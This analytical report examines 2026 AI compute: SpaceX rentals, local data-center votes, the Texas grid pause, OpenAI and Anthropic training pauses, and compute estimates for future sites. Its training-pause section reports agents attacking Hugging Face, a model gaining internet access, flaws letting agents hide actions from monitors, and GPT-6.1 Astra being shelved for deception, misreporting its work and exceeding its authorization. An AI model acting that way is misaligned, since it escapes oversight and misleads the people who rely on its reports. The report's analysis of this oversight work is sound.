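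SpaceX has not given up on its own models, though it could now rent out any chip it uses for Grok. Its May filing, quoted by Willison (2026), described Grok 5 as in training at Colossus 2. But in late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk was sidelining internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine, and that he had warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI.

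### The four questions

xAI decided on Colossus by about May 2024 and had 100,000 chips running by September. The change of user was faster still, since Anthropic expected its 300 MW within a month of the announcement.

SpaceX has already spent the money for Colossus, which Epoch AI estimates at $12.9 billion, but it can earn it back from tenants. If every chip in Anthropic's June agreement cost the same to rent, the fees for Colossus alone would cover that sum in about 15 months, before running costs. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX run into 2029 and could cost it up to $120.5 billion, but after the first months of 2027 either company can end them with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) estimates that they could end in late April and late June 2027. If they did, Anthropic would owe at most about $22 billion from December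 2026 until they ended, less than a fifth of that maximum.

Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI already use SpaceX's chips. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left, because compute is scarce. That is probably true while the shortage lasts, but in a slump several customers might give notice at the same time.

SpaceX can still decide how much compute to keep for Grok. Musk has said he might take capacity back if compute became extremely scarce, though under the contracts he could normally do so only after the initial period and with 90 days' notice. He has also said he would remove a customer whose AI harmed humanity. In November, an unconfirmed account of an Anthropic meeting suggested its agreement would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite,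 and Infobae found no report that either company had given notice.

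## Local votes and grid approvals in 2026

People in Memphis could challenge xAI's turbines only after the company had started running them. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to data centers to that dispute. By November 2026, residents of other American towns were voting on projects before construction began, and the governor of Texas had paused new grid connections. A town can refuse a site before anyone has ordered the chips for it, so decisions about sites could give the public a say early in the process. Whether they do depends on where the computing power goes after a refusal.

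### What voters decided

In early April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures for the year. Voters had decided six by the start of November, and they voted on another 41 in ten states on 3 November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favored limits in all six earlier votes and in 40 of the 41.

| Result on 3 November | Measures | Where |
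|---|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Partial ban approved | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Six-month moratorium approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees required | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Rezoning, land use or negotiating terms refused | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
| Non-binding vote against data centers | 9 | Illinois 7, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
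| Extra review of industrial projects rejected | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

According to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*, CNBC also reported 40 out of 41 but used Ballotpedia's analysis, so its figure is not a separate count. Other trackers found up to 47 measures, but Harwood was still the industry's only win.

Nine of the results were advisory, so Mother Jones overstates the outcome in reporting that voters everywhere except Harwood banned or halted construction. Many of the binding limits apply only to large sites, typically those above 25 MW, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Each building at Abilene needs about 100 MW for its servers alone, so a 25 MW cap rules out a campus for training the largest models but allows smaller data centers. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm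 elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW. One measure in Kansas is much harder to undo. It imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

State law often protects approved projects from new local rules, so the votes came too late to affect many of them. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters chose in the spring to require a public vote before the city creates large tax districts to support development. By then, builders were laying foundations there for a 1.3 GW Stargate site.

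### Bills, water and noise

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Isabel Nissley reports in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) that residents feared higher electricity bills, and many objected to noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials. The measures address these concerns. In Grove City, for example, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. None of the measures on Bonatesta's list restricts what the models inside a data center may do.

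In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. AI itself may therefore have played a larger role nationally, but the poll combined the two subjects, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about AI models. Angela Huffman, who campaigned for the ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she does not oppose AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

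### How a large site gets a grid connection

A developer asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size. Engineers simulate the grid to check whether its lines can carry the extra load at the busiest hours, and work out which upgrades the site would need. If the developer accepts the terms, the utility builds the lines and substations. In *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) note that new transmission lines typically take four to eight years in advanced economies, far longer than most data centers take.

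The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state and is overseen by the Public Utility Commission. In June 2026 the commission approved a new procedure under which ERCOT studies sites of 75 MW or more in batches, to see how several of them together would load the same lines. To enter the first batch, called Batch Zero, developers had to submit technical studies and post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. Under the original timetable, given in POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026), ERCOT would finish the study in April 2027 and tell each project how much power it could have in each year from 2028 to 2032.

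By July 2026, large users had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 474 GW of connections, about 90% of it for data centers. The grid's record demand is 91 GW. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the rule of thumb from OpenAI's executives, those data centers would cost about $21 trillion, 25 times what OpenAI expects to spend on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030.

Most of these data centers will never be built. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, as saying in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Developers can request power in several places and build only where they get it soonest. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, now requires them to disclose duplicate requests within the state.

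A place in the queue is also cheap compared with a data center. For a 1 GW site, the security is:

1,000 MW × $50,000 = $50 million

The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules under which a developer that withdraws would pay the utility's costs and get back 20% of what is left. It would lose at least $40 million, or about 0.1% of the cost of building and equipping the site. A developer unsure of its plans may therefore keep its place, much as SoftBank reserved more turbines than it needed. Batch Zero's entry requirements still excluded many projects. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports that, by ERCOT's preliminary numbers, 362 projects with 191.8 GW qualified and 373 projects with more than 300 GW did not.

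### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit every data center in the queue before approving any more connections. The order covered data centers of every size and type, including cryptocurrency mines. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic.

KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three exemptions to Abbott's pause: sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power without using the grid, and sites in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's territory. Work at Abilene could therefore continue. The exemption for self-powered sites gave developers in a hurry a reason to install gas generators on site. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center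 Connections* says this workaround leads companies to build near rural communities.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, postponed the Batch Zero study to check developers' information first. On 19 August, regulators admitted to state legislators that they had no explicit authority over effects such as noise and water use, and that they would rely on developers' voluntary statements, according to Mondaq's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026).

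Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits on 21 September. Within days, the state's environmental agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant to supply data centers, according to a report by two advocacy groups that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had not approved any permits.

On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, although ERCOT had not finished the audit. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen called on the agency's commissioners to resign. The first data center permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX, for its $24 billion project at Starbase.

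By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to make their answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it on 17 December. If the Batch Zero study then began and took as long as first planned, developers would get results in late July 2027 instead of April. Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, could stop the process again.

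### What companies offered

OpenAI responded to the vote two days after the election with new commitments on its data centers. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company repeated an earlier promise to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. It also promised "financial assurances" to protect other users of the grid if it delays or cancels a project. OpenAI said it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets. It also said it would publish its construction plans and noise projections before building, and set out its terms for each site in a "local compact".

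The financial assurances could matter most to residents who worry about their bills. If OpenAI pulled out early, an assurance could cover the kind of loss that Entergy's other customers in Louisiana may face when Meta's contract ends. It would also make the announced project more of a commitment, because withdrawal would be more expensive for OpenAI. But its value depends on the amount, and on whether OpenAI sets the money aside before it runs into trouble.

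OpenAI also promised to use less power when demand on the grid is high. Wu and colleagues estimated how much data center capacity this kind of flexibility could add by simulating three data centers on a standard test grid for a year. The grid could support 4,635 MW of data centers with inflexible computing work, and 6,232 MW, or 34% more, if operators postponed some jobs and sent some users' requests to a different site. Postponing jobs added 21% by itself, and moving requests added 5%. Real grids and workloads will differ from the simulation, but the flexibility that protects residents from shortages could also let companies connect more computing power without waiting for new lines.

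Anthropic made a similar promise about electricity costs in February, and Google later made one for a $17 billion data center in Wyoming. OpenAI wants lawmakers to require some of these practices. Its pledges address complaints about bills, noise and secrecy, but none of the pledges Deutscher lists would let residents refuse a project.

### Where refused projects go

Local opponents have stopped some large projects. A new ban in Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, blocks a $2 billion data center that Amazon planned to start building in 2028, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone land for a $6 billion project. After residents filled public meetings in Upper Sandusky, Smartland Energy withdrew its zoning request before the vote.

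It is too early to know where this capacity will go. Amazon would not have broken ground in Sunbury for more than a year, so it may find another site without losing any time. Analysts told Reuters that projects might move to other states, The Free Press Journal reports.

A refusal, like a local shortage of electricity, reduces total computing power only if sites are scarcer than chips. If chips are scarcer, companies can put the chips meant for Sunbury in another building. The Abilene expansion is only partly comparable, because the site was still available to Microsoft after OpenAI turned it down, while a ban removes a site altogether.

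Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW due to come online by 2027. The delayed capacity is about 6% of that figure, which probably understates the effect of opposition because some companies withdraw before a town adopts a ban. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, found that opponents blocked eight projects and delayed nine between March and June 2025. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) cautions that these numbers may be rising partly because companies are proposing more data centers. Neither count shows how many projects moved elsewhere.

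Companies would find it harder to avoid a refusal by a whole state. Texas has about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to GLJ Research, cited in The Free Press Journal. New York began a year-long data center moratorium in July 2026. The next governors of Texas and of Georgia, where OpenAI plans a 3.2 GW campus, campaigned partly on a moratorium, and Ohio's next governor supports a conditional one. Campaigners there also want a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would ban data centers above 25 MW.

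On this evidence, a town that refuses a data center mostly shifts computing power elsewhere, but long moratoriums in several large states could delay a substantial amount of it. Such moratoriums would also favor companies that already have approved sites, and the National Law Review reports early signs that these sites are becoming more valuable. Refusals could therefore affect who controls AI computing power even if the total stays the same.

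### The case for a vote on siting

The choice of sites is the only stage of the AI build-out on which many people can vote directly. TSMC's directors approve its factories, and OpenAI's leaders decide which models to release. According to Mother Jones, the activists want "a meaningful say in whether the facilities producing [pollution] get built". More than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives.

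Residents can't always get a local vote. The campaigners in Upper Sandusky qualified for the ballot with 229 valid signatures, 17 more than they needed, after going out to collect more in the last hours before the deadline. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax breaks for a data center, Ballotpedia reports.

People also have some influence through elections for public office. In 2025 Georgians elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates the state's electric utility. One of them, Peter Hubbard, said data centers were voters' second-biggest concern, close behind affordability.

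Voting on where data centers go is a poor way to influence AI models. Residents cannot use a zoning referendum to require more careful testing of models, and a town that bans a data center may also give up jobs and tax revenue. Refusals can also push projects towards places with less political power. According to Mother Jones, companies are already more likely to put data centers in communities of color. Still, residents have good reason to vote based on utility bills, water and noise, which affect them whatever the models do.

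### The four questions

The local votes took place on 3 November 2026, three months after Abbott's pause began. Within weeks or months, both changed what developers could do, but most of the effect on computing power would come from 2028 onwards, when Amazon planned to begin building in Sunbury and ERCOT's first allocations were to start.

These refusals, like the Dutch ban on EUV sales, are not commitments and can be reversed without penalty. Abbott's freeze on environmental permits lasted eight weeks. A local ban may last longer if lifting it requires another public vote. Withdrawing before construction costs developers little beyond land, planning and any security they have posted.

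Other businesses can use the land if zoning allows it, and other customers can use the spare grid capacity. The developer keeps its money and any chips it has ordered, and can use both elsewhere.

Companies could still choose other sites, and neither the votes nor the pause limited what they trained or released. Many of the remaining public decisions are up to state legislators. In Texas, a senior member of a House committee expects to pass a repeal of the sales tax exemption for data centers next session, according to Mondaq. Voters in Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote on a ban on 15 December.

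## The training pauses and the shelved model of 2026

The local votes and the Texas pause mostly affected data centers that had not been built. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training even though the chips were already installed, and OpenAI then withheld a model it had planned to release within weeks. These decisions test the rival view that choices about training and release matter more than hardware.

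### Four months of stops and restarts

Most of the pauses were in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI considered its largest RL runs some of its riskiest work because they can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason or background |
|---|---|---|
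| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down a service used for training, and pauses RL on its latest models meant for release for two weeks | Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows the development and release of Astra | Early evidence that Astra could carry out very serious cyberattacks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest RL run | It had put new safety and security requirements in place |
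| 31 August | Anthropic reports pausing higher-risk RL environments for several weeks | It had disclosed in July that its models breached three organizations during tests |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model in training had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did poorly in tests of honesty and of staying within its authorization |
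| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | It had repaired weaknesses in its defenses |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while researchers trained smaller models to check how they behaved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* dates the July shutdown to the 20th, so the hold on the largest run lasted at most 39 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the larger runs the company held back were for future versions of Astra, so the hold mainly affected later models. GPT-6 Astra itself came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI said it was slowing the model down.

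Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it also said it had halted external cyber evaluations.

OpenAI's September pause was wider but shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying that RL training and "internal inference" restarted on 1 October. Inference means running a finished or partly trained model, and "internal" implies that customers could still use OpenAI's released models during the pause. Training resumed without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

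The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under stricter rules, so the first round of repairs had not been enough. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

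Such decisions can take effect within hours. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the September behavior after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That was slower than OpenAI had intended under the procedure it announced in August, which says staff should pause an activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least when the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary.

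### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to handle longer and more complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

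Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," which Mint describes as one between persistence and restraint. A model that gives up on hard tasks is of little use, but one trained to persist may go past the limits its user set. OpenAI therefore could not remove the fault without risking some of the persistence that made the model worth selling.

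The press disagreed about how final the decision was. Mint's headline calls it a pause, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, calls it a cancellation. OpenAI did not release the model in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. It has not made clear whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of GPT-6.1 or was trained separately.

All the evidence about the model's faults comes from OpenAI, which gains some credit from announcing restraint. But OpenAI also gave up a product it had planned to build into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The loss was smaller because it had something else to sell. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, notes that GPT-6.1 Sol, the everyday model in the same generation, went on sale at the company's developer conference the day after the announcement.

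### The release in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November to its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers. Developers pay $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

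Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the model also came with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity requests, which OpenAI admits block some legitimate security research. Like GPT-6 Astra, the new model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the delay led to a model that OpenAI considers more dangerous in that respect than any it had released before.

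It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it replaced. Neither Newsroom America nor Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives the new model's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but gave no day, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better Astra, depending on the date it had in mind. GPT-6.2 itself may not have been late, because OpenAI might have released it in mid-November anyway. In that case, the decision removed one model from the series without changing the date of the next.

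### What two weeks of idle chips cost

OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no figure. The rental prices in SpaceX's filings allow an estimate. Anthropic's June agreement works out as follows, with 730 hours to the month:

$1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 chips ÷ 730 hours ≈ $5.27 per chip per hour

Google's agreement, at $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, comes to $11.46. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 chips at Abilene. If that many had stood idle for two weeks, or 336 hours:

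100,000 × 336 × $5.27 ≈ $177 million

100,000 × 336 × $11.46 ≈ $385 million

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which probably included the whole of the first pause. That is about $1.5 billion every two weeks, so the idle chips would have cost 12% to 25% of the company's revenue over a two-week pause. Over the 11 days in September, they would have cost $139 million to $303 million.

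These sums are probably too high, because OpenAI did not say how many chips the pauses affected and had other work for them. Most of the bill for the chips is due whether or not OpenAI uses them, so the loss from a pause is the value of the work they would have done. During an RL run, chips spend much of their time generating answers, which is also what they do when they serve customers. If half the idle chips had switched to serving customers who paid as much as the rental price, the loss would have been half as large, and if all of them had, there would have been no loss on the chips. This works only while customers want more computing power than OpenAI can supply and engineers can switch the chips quickly. The security work may also have kept some chips out of use.

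OpenAI also used some of the capacity for safety and alignment work, which it moved to the new, more secure environments first while many other workloads stayed paused.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced could use more computing power than the pause left idle. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it checks. If all 100,000 chips ran monitored inference, the monitoring would need the equivalent of 20,000 more. After ten weeks, it would have used as much computing power as is lost when 100,000 chips sit idle for two weeks, and unlike a pause, it has no end date.

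Shelving a finished model leaves no chips idle, so its cost comes from lost sales. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 10%, or about $11 million a day, a delay of 17 to 47 days would have cost $185 million to $511 million. The 10% is an assumption, but on these figures withholding a model can easily cost as much as pausing a training run.

### Construction and financing went on

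Oracle kept adding chips at Abilene while OpenAI held back its training. Between late May and 10 September, the site grew from four working buildings to six, which added roughly enough capacity for another run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI spent most of August waiting to restart its largest run, and signed the lease for its Ohio campus the same month.

Investment also continued. Oracle completed its fundraising for OpenAI's sites in November, and TSMC kept to its 2026 budget two weeks after OpenAI resumed training. But OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation than it had sought, and Bloomberg reports that the company postponed its public listing until 2027. The pauses may have contributed to investors' caution, but the midterm results and OpenAI's losses are enough to explain it.

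New capacity can make up for a short pause. Suppose that a run needs 90 days on 100,000 chips and stops halfway for two weeks. If builders add 50,000 chips in the meantime, the remaining 45 days of work take only 30:

45 + 14 + 30 = 89 days

The run finishes a day earlier than planned, assuming that the work spreads perfectly over the extra chips, which it rarely does. Without the pause, the company could have finished even sooner or used the new chips for another project. But it can still meet the planned release date, and the faster its hardware grows, the longer it can pause without missing that date.

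### Amodei's proposal and the companies that might not wait

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the whole industry slow down in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out three steps: evaluators from outside organizations working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

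The main objection is that a company that slows down alone loses its place to others that have the chips to continue. Anthropic had relied on this argument. It once promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei's second step addresses this problem, since a company gives up less by slowing down if the others do too.

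A coordinated slowdown needs nearly all the companies with large clusters to take part. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta owns the fourth-largest AI data center in Epoch AI's ranking, so it could take advantage of a pause it had not joined. But Zuckerberg also said Meta had delayed a model of its own, and he objected to a common slowdown rather than to caution by individual companies.

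Competitors kept releasing models without waiting for OpenAI. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Anthropic and Google would probably have released these models whatever OpenAI did. When GPT-6.2 Astra arrived, it scored 62 on the index, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 but ahead of Carbon at 60 and the older Astra at about 57. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slower pace two months earlier, therefore had the leading model on that index.

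### Stopping a model or postponing it

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which would otherwise have gone on sale in October, shows that neither installed chips nor the need to repay their cost forces a company to release a particular model. OpenAI had a strong financial reason to release it, and competitors were close behind. No law appears to have required the company to hold it back. When OpenAI slowed the earlier Astra in August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

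The argument for the opposite reading is that the delays were short. The longest hold on a training run lasted at most five and a half weeks, and the gap left by the shelved model lasted at most seven weeks. OpenAI did not present its summer slowdown as more than a postponement. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company said in August it would eventually release Astra. By the end of November the company had more chips, a stronger model on sale and more capacity under contract than before the first pause.

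The second reading better fits the timing and capability of the models released in 2026. A late decision shifted both by weeks, and competitors supplied customers with models of similar strength. The first reading better fits how the models behaved. OpenAI withheld a model from the public because it considered the model too deceptive, and the stronger models from Anthropic and Google may not have had the same fault. A deceptive agent released in October could have harmed people even if an equally capable one was due in November.

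In each of these cases, OpenAI believed it could solve the problem within weeks. Nobody has yet had to decide what to do with a model that keeps failing its safety tests for a year. Idle chips alone would probably not force a company to give in. Leaving 100,000 of them unused for six months would cost about $2.3 billion to $5 billion at the rental prices above, less than half of OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Losing customers to competitors for six months would be much harder to bear. Whether one company can keep up a long pause therefore depends on what its competitors do and how many of them have enough chips to replace it.

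### The four questions

OpenAI and Anthropic made these decisions between July and September 2026, and most took effect at once. OpenAI stopped the September run within hours of the first alert. Customers were affected later, when no new Astra came out in October.

A company can end a training pause without paying anyone, so a pause is not a commitment. The company loses by continuing it, and the loss grows with the number of idle chips and the time competitors have to catch up or pull ahead. Shelving a model is about as easy to reverse, since OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra at any time if it had changed its mind about the risk.

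OpenAI could still use the chips throughout to run safety tests, train smaller models or serve customers. Nobody outside the company could use the withheld model, GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas another company can use a data center that its first tenant has given up.

OpenAI still had to decide how to train the next version, how much risk to accept during training, which tests the model had to pass and who could use its strongest cyber skills. On 1 September, four days after restarting its largest training run, the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

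## How far committed hardware determines what models can do

OpenAI's pauses and its withheld model shifted release dates by weeks. Hardware commitments affect how much computation can go into a model, and a planned site's power supply gives a rough estimate of that amount years ahead.

### From two gigawatts to one training run

OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, should draw 2 GW, 1.4 GW of it for servers, when builders finish it in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the site to hold 4.2 million H100-equivalents by then. If one training run used all of them for 100 days, it would perform:

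4.2 million × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations

The calculation assumes that chips reach 35% of an H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers, because they spend part of a training run waiting for data and for each other. The result is about 25 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025.

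The power supply alone does not settle this total. Epoch AI worked out the 4.2 million from the site's power and the trend in chips' energy efficiency. Its figure implies 3,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of server power, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene, so it depends on chips that Nvidia will sell in 2027 and 2028. The total also depends on how the developer uses the site:

| Case | H100-equivalents | Days | Operations | Multiple of Grok 4 |
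|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, on time | 4.2 million | 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 25 |
| Whole site, one year late | 4.2 million | 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 25 |
| Quarter of the site | 1.05 million | 100 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 6 |
| Quarter of the site for nine months | 1.05 million | 270 | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 17 |
| Whole site with chips like Abilene's | 1.7 million | 100 | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| Whole site at 10% of top speed | 4.2 million | 100 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 7 |

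A 25-fold increase over the three and a half years after Grok 4 means that training compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A year's delay would lower that to about 2, though the run itself would be the same size. The largest training runs had been growing by a factor of 5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Even if Shackelford opens on time, a run there would fall well below that trend unless OpenAI trains across several sites at once.

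A developer with only a quarter of the site can make up much of the difference by training for longer. But Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach that limit around 2027.

The number of operations a run performs depends as much on the training method as on the share of the site it uses. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of top speed in pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For reinforcement learning, it assumes at most 20%. A run made up mostly of reinforcement learning could therefore perform less than a third of the operations in the first row. Training with 8-bit numbers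 can roughly double the total.

### How developers divide their compute

Using a whole 2 GW site for a 100-day training run sounds extravagant, because developers use only a small part of their compute for final training runs, which produce the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models.

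MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, show a similar pattern. They had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. They probably made up a larger share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Developers also need compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took about a tenth of research compute, they used around 5% of the company's total.

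By that standard, the Shackelford run would not take an excessive share of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the United States should together hold about 18 million H100-equivalents. Running one site with 4.2 million for 100 days would use about 6% of the computing all seven could do in a year. OpenAI also rents capacity elsewhere, so the run's share of its total compute would be lower. If OpenAI divides its compute in 2029 as it did in 2025, it will have enough for a run of this size.

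Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* has only 4% of compute going to research experiments in 2024, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute that year. Epoch AI's broad definition of experiments may explain part of the gap. Still, a forecast that starts from 4% leaves more room for experiments to grow than OpenAI probably had.

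Customer demand could again change how developers divide compute between research and sales. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand is growing about 10-fold. The largest cloud companies planned nearly $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Each chip that a developer keeps for research therefore costs it more in lost sales than it did a year earlier. A company with debts to pay may decide to use only a quarter of the site for training, and its construction contracts would not prevent this.

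### Gains from better algorithms

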